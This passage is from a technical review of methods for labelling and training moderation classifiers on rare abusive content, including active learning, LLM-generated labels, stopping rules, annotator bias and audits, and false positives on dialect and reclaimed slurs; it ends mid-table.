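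Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to the seed set. A model whose only hateful training examples target Muslims confidently classifies hate against other groups as harmless, so uncertainty sampling rarely selects it, and the labelled set grows mainly with comments similar to those already in it. Of the 69 hateful comments that least-confidence sampling selected, 39% were about religions other than Islam, compared with 64% of the hateful comments in the pool. Discriminative active learning selected 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about other religions.

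But the seed set cannot be the whole explanation. Least-confidence sampling gave annotators about 27 hateful comments about other religions, compared with an expected eight or so in 1,000 random labels, yet random sampling led to much higher recall. Least confidence also did badly on hate against Muslims, which the seed set covered. In a control test with a seed set drawn from all the religions, it found only 5% of the hate speech, compared with 35% for random sampling and 55% for discriminative active learning. A likely reason is that when a model is this inaccurate, the items it scores near 0.5 are mostly confusing negatives. Training on many of them could make the model less likely to flag anything similar.

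The news articles produced nearly the opposite ranking because the task was easier. Between 50% and 60% of the unlabelled articles that the model classed as positive were positive, compared with about 10% of the comments. Once annotators had labelled a few sports articles, the model recognised the rest, and uncertainty sampling could collect plenty of positives and negatives. Least-confidence sampling selected 219 positives and discriminative active learning only 83, because most articles that look unlike the labelled set are negatives. This explanation is Silcock and Löwe's best guess, since two datasets are not enough to prove it. They also cannot explain why Core-Set, which ignores the scores as discriminative active learning does, did no better than random sampling on hate speech.

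Precision on hate speech stayed below 20% for every strategy, so more than four in five flagged comments were not hate speech. But even 10% precision is more than seven times the 1.34% that random labelling would yield.

The experiment was also limited to one small language model, DistilRoBERTa, and one budget. A real keyword search would probably find more than one group. The experiment's 1.34% rate is also over 30 times the rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues first reported. In a log like theirs, discriminative active learning might fill its batches with unusual but harmless messages, such as computer code or text in rare languages. A team could reduce this risk by first removing messages that score below a very low cut-off, as long as it checks what it removes.

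### A pool that a language model has already filtered

Hakimi and colleagues tested active learning in a pool where positives were common. They had first used a language model to remove TikTok comments that did not discuss immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the remaining 25,974 comments as hostile to immigrants. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these comments. The researchers kept 1,200 comments with several labels each for evaluation and used the other 3,800 as the pool. They started with 30 comments, balanced between the two classes and across six political parties, and added 50 in each of ten rounds.

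The study compared entropy, BALD, Core-Set and BADGE with random sampling, using four small language models and ten runs of each. No strategy reliably beat random sampling. Entropy came closest, with a higher average over the rounds in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only by a tiny amount. With human labels, for example, entropy averaged 0.658 and random sampling 0.647. The table gives the final test-set scores as F1 averaged over the hostile and non-hostile classes. The costs are for labelling only.

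| Training labels | Cost in dollars | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | 44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | 44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | 316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

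Hakimi and colleagues caution that the filter may explain why active learning added so little. If the filter missed no hostile comments, about 2% of the original 277,902 comments were hostile, and filtering made them about 11 times as common. OpenAI's selection procedure achieved a similar gain over random labelling. A random sample of 500 comments from the filtered pool would contain over 100 hostile ones, enough for a model to learn from without further selection. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how much active learning would help on an unfiltered log.

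### Labels from a language model

The last row of the table suggests that a team might not need human labels for training. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole filtered pool for about $28, and the filter cost another $6. For three of the four language models, training on those labels gave better results than training on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The exception was german-bert, which did better with the human labels.

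Most of the advantage of GPT-5.2's labels came from their quantity. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were almost equal, except on ModernGBERT, where GPT-5.2's labels did better. But GPT-5.2's labels cost about a tenth of a cent each and human labels about eight cents, so a team can buy far more GPT-5.2 labels for the same money.

The number of questions also affected the labels. The researchers asked both the crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When they asked GPT-5.2 a single question instead, it labelled 30.2% of the pool as hostile rather than 21.8%, largely because it confused criticism of policy with hostility towards people. Its agreement with the crowdworkers' majority on the test set fell from 84.4% to 77.3%. Even with two questions, every language model the researchers tried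 flagged too many comments about border control as hostile. Qwen3.5, an open model that teams can run themselves, flagged more harmless comments than GPT-5.2, and models trained on its labels only roughly matched those trained on human labels.

Models trained on language-model labels are more often confident when they are wrong, which makes their errors harder to find. When a model trained on the 3,800 human labels was wrong, it was more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the language model. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's 24,774 labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Uncertainty sampling selects items scored near 0.5, so it would miss these confident errors in the next round. A team that trains on such labels should also have people label a random sample of confidently scored items.

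The comparison covers one task in one language. The researchers used GPT-5.2's single-question labels to choose which comments people would label, including those in the test set. The crowdworkers were not experts, and the prices are from late 2025. Hakimi and colleagues still recommend human labels for evaluation. Without them, a team would be measuring how closely one model's labels match another's.

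### Why the studies disagree

Kirk and colleagues tested active learning for abuse detection on pools of 20,000 texts that were 50%, 10% or 5% abusive, starting from 20 texts found with keywords. Least-confidence sampling beat random sampling in every pool. With 5% abuse on Wikipedia, a model reached an F1 score of 0.855 within 2,000 labels chosen this way, compared with 0.807 for a model trained on all 20,000. At 5% and 10% abuse, the strategy also needed 100 to 150 fewer labels than random sampling to reach 90% of the full model's score. It helped most when abuse was scarce, because it kept picking abusive texts until the labelled set was nearly balanced.

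| Study | Positives in the pool | Seed set | Uncertainty sampling against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 5% to 50% | 20 texts, mostly found with keywords | better, especially at 5% and 10% |
| Silcock and Löwe, news | 1% | 100 articles, one topic among the positives | much better |
| Silcock and Löwe, hate speech | 1.34% | 100 comments, one group among the positives | worse |
| Hakimi and colleagues | about 22% | 30 comments, balanced | about equal |

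Prevalence explains part of this. A strategy that finds more positives has an advantage when 5% of the pool is positive, but little room to improve on random sampling when a fifth is, because random sampling already supplies plenty. But prevalence does not explain the difference between the two results from Silcock and Löwe, who had similar shares of positives and similarly one-sided seed sets. That difference seems to come from how well the first models could separate the classes. This also fits the results of Kirk and colleagues, who note that most of the abuse in their data is explicit. A model can learn to recognise slurs from a few examples, and then its uncertain cases are informative.

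Kirk and colleagues did not measure which kinds of abuse their models missed, so a high F1 score could have hidden the sort of gap that Silcock and Löwe found. Future comparisons should report recall for each targeted group or type of wording. Otherwise, a strategy that finds thousands of openly abusive messages but no veiled threats can appear best.

A team can run its own small version of the test. For the first few rounds, it labels two batches of equal size from the same pool, one chosen by its strategy and one at random, trains a model on each, and compares the models on a shared test set. The test set needs enough positives to show a real difference. With 63 positives and a recall of about 35%, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points, so a five-point difference could easily be chance. If the first model's precision is well below 50%, as in the hate speech experiment, the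 team should put less of the batch into uncertain items and more into likely positives, random items and items unlike those already labelled.

### When to stop

Lawyers searching documents for a court case run the same loop, but they need to know when they have found enough. They usually aim for a level of recall, such as 70% of all relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* sorts stopping rules into three kinds. Sample-based rules measure progress against a random sample that people label separately. Interventional rules change how the loop selects documents so that its own labels can be used to estimate recall, which makes the search less efficient. Heuristic rules use only the labels that the search produces anyway.

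A random sample gives the most trustworthy answer, but for rare content it takes a great many labels. Estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

positives. Finding them takes about 38,500 random labels at a prevalence of 1%, and 385,000 at 0.1%.

A smaller sample can still show that recall is above some minimum. Suppose a team finds ten positives by random labelling, hides them from the loop, and stops the loop once it has found all ten again. The loop would stop before reaching 70% recall only if all ten were among the first 70% of positives it found, and the chance of that is at most $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. In the invented log, finding the ten would take about 10,000 random labels.

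Waiting until the loop finds all ten hidden positives often means searching for too long, because recall has reached 91% on average by then and the target is only 70%. With 30 hidden positives, the team could stop after finding 26 and be 95% confident of having met the target, at an average recall of 84%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of labeling for this reason. However, finding 30 positives would take 30,000 random labels in the invented log, so very rare content is unlikely to benefit.

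Many teams instead recalculate recall on the sample after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues prove that this stops too early on average, because each check is another chance for a lucky estimate. If the target is 50% and the sample contains $n$ positives, the average recall at the stopping point in a very large collection is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

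With ten positives, that is 45%. Requiring one more positive in the sample before stopping is usually enough to correct the average, but guaranteeing the result of a single search requires a margin like the one in the example with 30.

Heuristic stopping rules don't need the extra labels. The simplest rule is to stop when a batch contains few positives. Another is to stop when no remaining document has a probability of being positive above 0.1. The knee method plots positives found against documents read and stops when the curve is much steeper before its bend than after it. Once the search has found 150 positives, the slope before the bend must be at least six times the slope after it.

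The paper also proposes a rule called Quant, which estimates recall by adding up the model's probabilities $p_i$ over the reviewed documents $R$ and the unreviewed ones $U$:

$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} p_i}{\sum_{i \in R} p_i + \sum_{i \in U} p_i}$$

QuantCI, a more cautious version, stops only when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval reaches the target. The researchers compared the rules on 45 categories of news articles, with ten runs each. The figures show the average cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, including the cost of further reading when a rule stops too soon.

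| Rule | 70% recall target | 90% recall target |
|---|---|---|
| One batch with at most 10% positives | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| The same, after three more rounds | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| No remaining probability above 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Knee method | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Quant | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| QuantCI | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Stopping after one poor batch was by far the worst rule. It would be useless in the invented log, where only 3.85% of messages above the middle cut-off are positives, so the loop might stop after the first round. A team can set a lower limit by deciding how many labels another positive is worth. If it would pay for 200 labels to find one positive, it should continue until the yield stays below 0.5% for several rounds. It should calculate the yield only from the parts of each batch chosen to find positives, because the random share has a low yield from the start.

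Quant depends on calibrated probabilities, and it tends to stop too early in difficult categories, where the model gives low probabilities to many relevant documents. Suppose a team has found all 800 flagged positives in the invented log, and the model gives each of the 979,220 unflagged messages a probability of 0.00005. The rule would estimate that about 49 positives were missed, when the true number is 200, and would put recall at 94% instead of 80%. None of the heuristic rules can reveal a kind of abuse to which the model confidently assigns low probabilities.

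Newer methods are more flexible about the recall target. Bin-Hezam's *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) trains one stopping model that works for several levels of recall. Two proposals from medical and scientific reviewing drop the recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) recommends stopping when there is enough evidence to make the decision, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the expected benefit of a better decision against the effort of reading more documents.

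This suits moderation teams better than a recall target, because they rarely need to find every positive in a log. A team training a classifier can stop when several rounds in a row bring no improvement on its test set, including on the rarer kinds of abuse. Kirk and colleagues capped their runs at 2,000 labels because further rounds had made no difference in early trials. A team choosing between two moderation models can stop once more labels are unlikely to change its choice, even if hundreds of positives remain unlabelled.

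## Labelling the selected conversations and auditing the labels

A team uses annotators' labels both to train the next model and to test it. If annotators keep making the same mistake, the model learns it and the test counts it as correct. The team can prevent some of these mistakes by choosing carefully what annotators see, but it has to look for the rest after labelling.

### What annotators need in front of them

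Markov and colleagues found that when OpenAI's instructions were imprecise, annotators fell back on their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training. OpenAI's written policy therefore describes acceptable content close to the boundary as well as violations. For hate, the acceptable content includes neutral statements about a group's identity and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. The policy also separates derogatory stereotypes from calls for violence, and such subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between annotators.

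The company held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and disagreements between outside annotators and its own auditors. It then added examples and clearer definitions to the policy. A team that does this should store the policy version with each label, because a revised definition can make older labels wrong.

Annotators also need enough of the conversation to judge the message. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators read each comment alongside the news outlet's tweet and the full article it responded to. In a chat log, the equivalent context is the earlier messages and the chatbot's reply. But if the model scores single messages, a label that depends on earlier ones trains it on a judgment that requires information missing from its input. The team can mark the message being labelled and ask annotators whether they needed the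 context to decide.

Sometimes even the full text is not enough to decide on a label. Kath and colleagues give the example of "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can be neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. Giving labellers an "unclear" option is better than forcing them to guess.

### Why the score should stay hidden

People tend to adopt what they see, so showing annotators the model's score could sway their labels, even though it would tell them where to look closely. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to assign themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some of the crowdworkers saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

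| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the workers' majority as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the workers' labels moving closer to its own. The suggestions also distorted how common the themes seemed. One rare theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 excerpts to 19. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

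A model's output may sway abuse labels less than it sways theme labels, because spotting a threat is less open to interpretation than assigning themes. But pre-screening makes any such effect worse. The model has already chosen the message, and if its score also sways the label, the next model is trained on labels that partly reflect the previous model's score but are recorded as human judgements.

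Numbers sway experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people working in pathology moved from their first estimate towards one from an AI system:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

On average, people moved 0.51 of the way from their first estimate to the AI's, so someone who first said 20 and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would typically end up near 40. They moved further under time pressure, which is normal in a labelling queue.

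*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people's decisions about tutoring. When shown an incorrect AI label, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and crowdworkers 76% of the time. People who saw no AI label were wrong significantly less often on the same questions.

*ComplLLM* (2026) is closer to chat moderation. In its experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations between users and chatbots were toxic, and their answers were scored against the majority vote of a larger pool. Showing them a model's prediction did not raise their accuracy, which was 48.2% with the prediction and 49.8% without it. Pointing out specific features of the conversation raised accuracy to 60.9%. However, everyone also saw a label from one demographic group of annotators, so the experiment does not show how accurate people would have been unaided.

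A team can still use the model to catch oversights if annotators see its output only after making their first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this with a language model, which found several cases that people had missed. The team should keep both the first and revised labels, and use the first to measure agreement. It should also avoid revealing the score indirectly, for example by sorting the queue from highest to lowest score or naming it "high risk".

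### How the share of positives changes judgements

People judge the same item differently depending on what else is in the queue. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on tasks such as baggage screening, where miss rates rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite effect, in which participants began to judge innocuous requests unethical as unethical ones became rarer. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people's concept of mental illness also widened slightly when symptoms became less common.

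Feedback seems to account for much of the difference. When people learn after each item whether they were right, a long run of confirmed negatives makes them reluctant to answer "yes". Without feedback, they may start to doubt their idea of the target and widen it. But Caruso and colleagues note that in several realistic search tasks, removing feedback stopped people from becoming too cautious without making them too lenient.

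Labelling queues often include test items with known answers to give labellers feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback using images of blood cells, some of them cancerous. It first reanalyses an experiment in which students knew how common cancerous cells were. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

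Taking a majority vote does not fix this. If each annotator independently recognises a positive with probability $p$, the chance that at least two out of three do is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If one person catches a positive with probability $p = 0.7$, a majority of three catches 78% of positives. With $p = 0.489$, a majority of three catches only 48.4%, slightly fewer than one person would, and larger groups catch even fewer. The actual miss rate in the 10% condition did rise as the groups grew.

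The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. People received feedback on a third of all items, and the researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of those items were cancerous. When 20% were, individual labellers missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% were, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

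Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities with the same two-number formula used to correct model scores, averaged nine people's answers, and corrected the average again. With feedback that was 20% positive, this cut the miss rate from 28% with a simple vote to about 9%, while false alarms stayed around 3%. Without the second correction, the miss rate was about 55%.

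These results come from images with a medically established answer, but whether a conversation is abusive seldom has an established answer. The evidence from text is more limited. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) had workers judge whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. When only three were relevant and those came last, workers wrongly accepted many irrelevant ones. When half were relevant, order made no significant difference. The experiment used one topic and only 20 workers per condition. A talk at the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, held by Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reported that annotators were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive the later it came in a batch of 50.

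The safest approach is to shuffle all parts of a batch together, in a different order for each annotator. In the batch of 2,000 planned for the invented log, about 13% of the messages are positives, but the 400 in the random share would probably contain at most one. An annotator who read only those 400 would see a very different share of positives from one who read the uncertain messages, half of which are positives. Where the team gives feedback, it can make about half of the test items positive.

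### Splitting one judgement into two

Hakimi and colleagues began their study of German TikTok comments by asking annotators a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. In a pilot, ten annotators with detailed written guidelines agreed only slightly more than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, where 0 is chance). They disagreed about where criticism of a policy became hostility towards people.

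The researchers replaced the question with two:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, calls for deportation or blame for social or economic problems?

A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if annotators answer yes to two questions, whether it refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. One commenter wrote of having been a foreigner in Germany for 50 years without ever being unemployed. All six annotators agreed that this comment referred to immigrants and did not portray them negatively. Another comment said that the AfD, a far-right party, "is against criminal Ukrainians". All six agreed that it referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. Because the questions were separate, the researchers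 could see that the second criterion needed work, and not only that people disagreed.

The same method suits chat logs. For self-harm, annotators could record whether the message mentions it, whether the user is talking about themselves, and whether they express an intention to act. A novelist's research question and a plea for help would then get different labels even if they use the same words.

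The layout of the form also matters. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled the same tweets on five versions of a form, one of which reversed the order of the questions about hate speech and offensive language. The Destatis conference talk on the same experiment reported that models trained on the five sets of labels differed considerably in performance and predictions. A team should therefore settle the layout and question order before it starts and keep them for later rounds. Otherwise, a change in the form may look like a change in how common hate is.

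### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is almost always high for rare content. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 messages and each marks 10 as positive, with 5 in common. They agree on 990 messages, or 99%, even though each marked only half of the other's positives.

Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

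$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If both people marked 1% of messages at random, they would agree on $0.01^2 + 0.99^2$, or 98.02%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or 0.49. Cohen's kappa works for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more by averaging agreement over all pairs of labels for each item.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

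Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works when different people label different items. Hakimi and colleagues switched to it because three of the six annotators labelled each comment in their main round, and which three varied between comments. Alpha was 0.49 on 200 comments that all six labelled and 0.43 on the 950 comments with three labels each.

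Splitting the question does not by itself explain the rise in agreement from 0.175 to 0.49. The researchers also recruited new annotators and dropped two of the eight, one for failing attention checks and one for agreeing too little with the others. Removing a person for disagreeing raises agreement whatever the question. The two figures also use different formulas, but this matters less, since alpha and Fleiss' kappa would differ by less than 0.002 on a complete set of about 500 labels. Splitting the question probably helped, but only a trial that randomly assigned similar annotators to each version could show how much.

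Kappa and alpha also depend on how common positives are. If the two people in the example had disagreed on the same 10 of 1,000 messages but had each marked half of all the messages positive, kappa would be 0.98. The team therefore cannot directly compare agreement on a selected batch with agreement on random traffic. With each agreement figure, the team should report the share of positives and how often a second annotator confirms a positive.

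Annotators also contradict their own earlier labels. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* found that annotators who labelled hate speech twice matched their first labels less often than researchers usually assume. Having annotators relabel a few old items shows how much of the disagreement between them comes from each person's own inconsistency.

### When to keep a disagreement

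A majority vote is reasonable when the minority misread the message or overlooked a rule. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the comments where it had been unanimous, but with the majority on only 71.8% of those where it had split. A majority label is therefore much weaker evidence when the crowd split than when it was unanimous, and people using a dataset that stores only the majority label can't tell which happened.

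Annotators sometimes disagree consistently on particular topics. One of the six annotators marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the others marked between 18% and 33%. This annotator was close to the rest on comments that simply urged people to vote for the AfD. If the team settles such disagreements by majority vote, it decides a real question about the policy without discussing it. If only one person labels each training item, the label also depends heavily on who labels it, so the team should spread every topic across all its annotators.

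Labels also depend on who gives them. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which people prone to self-criticism labelled significantly more messages as harmful. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) argues that when raters do not represent the users, some groups get less protection from content they find toxic. For example, if two members of a targeted group read a message as a threat and five outsiders don't, a majority vote discards the judgments of the two people most likely to recognise one.

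When labellers disagree, the team should first check whether a clearer policy would resolve the disagreement. If it wouldn't, the team can keep every vote and train on the share of votes for the majority label, so that a four-to-two split becomes 0.67 instead of 1. The team should expect many such splits because uncertainty sampling tends to pick messages that people also find hard to label.

### OpenAI's audit, step by step

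Auditors are usually more experienced staff who relabel a sample of the annotators' work. Markov and colleagues rejected accuracy, the share of labels the auditor agrees with, as a measure of that work. In their selected batches, 1.85% of texts involved self-harm, which is 37 in a batch of 2,000. An annotator who marked everything harmless would miss all 37 and still be 98.15% accurate. One who found 20 of them and wrongly marked 10 harmless texts as self-harm would be 98.65% accurate. Their F1 scores for self-harm differ far more, at 0 and 0.60.

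OpenAI's team instead audits each category as follows:

1. Pick 10 random texts that annotators labelled as undesired. These reveal false positives.
2. Pick 10 random texts that the model gave a probability above 50%. These give an idea of how many positives annotators miss.
3. Have auditors label all 20.
4. Calculate the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditors' labels as correct.
5. Retrain annotators on the categories with low scores.

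Suppose auditors confirm 8 of the first 10. They judge 7 of the second 10 undesired, and the annotators had labelled 5 of those 7 undesired. The annotators therefore have 13 correct positives, 2 false positives and 2 misses, for an F1 score of 26/30, or 0.87.

An audit of twenty texts can reveal little more than a category that has gone badly wrong. Catching 5 of 7 positives is consistent with a true recall from 29% to 96%. Pooling ten such audits, with 50 of 70 positives caught, would narrow the range to roughly 60% to 82%. The second step also relies on the model's scores, so the audit can never include a disguised insult that both the model and the annotator missed. Adding a few texts that annotators labelled harmless but that reached the batch through user reports or other signals would cover part of this gap.

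OpenAI's team also periodically checks the whole training set for wrong labels. It splits the set into two halves, trains a model on each, and has each model score the half it did not train on, because a model can memorise a wrong label from its training data and then predict it. The team flags every text where the prediction contradicts the label, and auditors review a random sample of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the sample has wrong labels, annotators relabel all the flagged texts.

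For example, suppose the models flag 3,000 texts out of 60,000, and auditors find 70 wrong labels in a sample of 200, or 35%. All 3,000 then go back to annotators, who should correct about 1,050. If auditors had found 50 wrong labels, or 25%, the rule would not require relabelling, and about 750 errors could remain. For a category with only a few hundred positives, a lower limit is safer. The check works best on scattered mistakes, because if annotators consistently label veiled threats as harmless, both halves contain the same error and both models learn it.

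### Choosing which old labels to redo

Many teams inherit a large set of labels from past moderation decisions. *Denoising Labeled Data for Comment Moderation Using Active Learning* (Pelicon, Karan and colleagues, 2024) uses active learning to decide which of these labels to correct. Its data are comments from 24sata, a Croatian newspaper whose moderators cannot keep up at busy times, and comments that nobody has read are labelled "not offensive" by default. Negative labels in a chat log can be just as uninformative if they only mean that no one reported the message, so a team should record whether a person read each item.

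The researchers trained an initial model on 1,700 carefully relabelled comments. In each of ten rounds, a selection method picked 50 comments from the noisy data, an annotator relabelled them, and the researchers retrained the model. They compared BADGE, DBAL (a close relative of BALD) and variance of gradients. The first two work much as they do in ordinary active learning. Variance of gradients saves copies of the model during training and picks the comments whose influence on the predictions changes most from copy to copy.

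Variance of gradients produced the best model and stayed useful through all ten rounds. BADGE helped for about five rounds and less after that, while DBAL did no better than the baselines. BADGE found the most wrong labels, about 25 of the 50 each round, so the method that corrects the most errors does not necessarily produce the best model.

The experiment's random baseline added comments with their original labels, and no run relabelled a random selection. The experiment therefore shows that relabelling helps, but not that active learning chooses better comments to relabel than random selection does. A team can test this by splitting one round's relabelling budget equally between comments chosen by active learning and comments chosen at random.

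### What the work does to annotators

Pre-screening makes labelling more efficient by concentrating harmful text. At the rates Markov and colleagues report, 2,000 selected texts contain about 800 undesired ones, compared with about 70 in a random batch. At thirty seconds per label, annotators would see an undesired text every 75 seconds instead of every 15 minutes. If three people label every text, they see undesired texts 2,400 times in total. If the team needed the same 800 undesired texts from random labelling, people would see just as many, but over roughly 12 times as many hours.

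*Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) cites evidence that daily exposure to harmful content can cause emotional distress and severe psychological trauma. It mentions blurring images and removing their colour as ways to reduce the impact. Text is harder to soften because the exact words often determine the label. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that rewrites hateful comments in milder language for moderators. Participants felt that it protected them, but measurements of their well-being did not show the benefit they described.

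The more dependable remedy is to limit how much each person reads. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) proposes setting a threshold for each moderator and counting how many items above it they see. The team can use model scores to cap the number of high-scoring messages in each shift and mix in ordinary ones, without showing annotators the scores. Removing near-duplicates before labelling also reduces the reading, as does reserving triple labelling for the test set and disputed items. Annotators should also be able to skip an item without giving a reason. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, annotators could skip any article for personal reasons and none did, so the option need not leave many items unlabelled. A warning before each severe message would reveal the score, so it is better to warn people at the start of a session.

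### The privacy of the people in the logs

A moderation model selects the conversations that users would least want a stranger to read, such as those about suicide, sex or abuse at home. Masking names and phone numbers helps, but a user who describes a divorce, a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable.

Annotators need context, but every extra message they read reveals more about the user. One compromise is to show a few messages on either side of the flagged one, let annotators open more if they can't decide, and record each time they do. Before labelling starts, the team must check that the terms its users accepted allow staff or outside contractors to read flagged conversations. It should also check how long it may keep the copies, and whether users who opted out of model training also opted out of this kind of review.

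## False positives on dialect, slang, reclaimed slurs and context-dependent insults

Moderation models more often wrongly flag people who write in a dialect, insult their friends as a joke, or use a slur for a group they belong to. If annotators recognise the mistake, their labels help the next model avoid it, but if they repeat it, the next model will probably make it more often.

### How ordinary words come to count as abuse

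If a harmless phrase appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier can learn to give higher abuse scores to text that contains it. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's model could classify the words "all immigrants" on their own as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. Some of the 17 disguised the violent word, as in "k1ll", so the model may have learned the phrase more easily than the threat.

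To find other phrases like this, the team deleted words from training examples as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and the others included stray punctuation. The method needs no new labels, so any team that can run its model with little compute can try it.

Annotators can also introduce bias. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the research on this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. It goes back to a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly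 less likely to label it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labelling. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The same annotators can therefore cause both false positives and misses.

Large language models have a similar bias against a much more common word, "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments on news sites. Among comments that most human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word and 50.9% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 5.9% and 10.0%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

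The word "you" itself caused many of the flags. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. All seven language models they tested flagged harmless comments more often if the comments contained "you".

This bias can distort research findings as well as training data. Deeper replies more often address someone as "you", so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while human labels showed a slight fall. The bias may matter less for chatbot logs. In one set of these, where most harmless turns contain "you", the word did not raise Haiku's false positive rate.

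### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs are harder to classify because the same word can be an attack or a sign of closeness. In November 2026, Chance and Chang published an audit of eight language models on 300 social media posts, with Perspective as a baseline. Of these posts, 100 contained the n-word, 100 the b-word and 100 a homophobic slur beginning with f.

The posts and labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-one people from the affected communities labelled the posts, with at least five reading each one. They had to assume each post's author belonged to the group and say whether the slur expressed pride, closeness or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and closeness as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory". About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

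The researchers prompted the general-purpose models to classify each use as reclaimed or derogatory. They did not do this with ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, which detect only whether a text is harmful, and they recorded every flag from these three as "derogatory". In the table, F1 measures how well a system identified reclaimed uses.

| System | Asked whether the use was reclaimed | Result | F1 after adding definitions |
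|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | highest F1 of the general models | rose |
| Gemma 2 | yes | among the weakest at first | rose |
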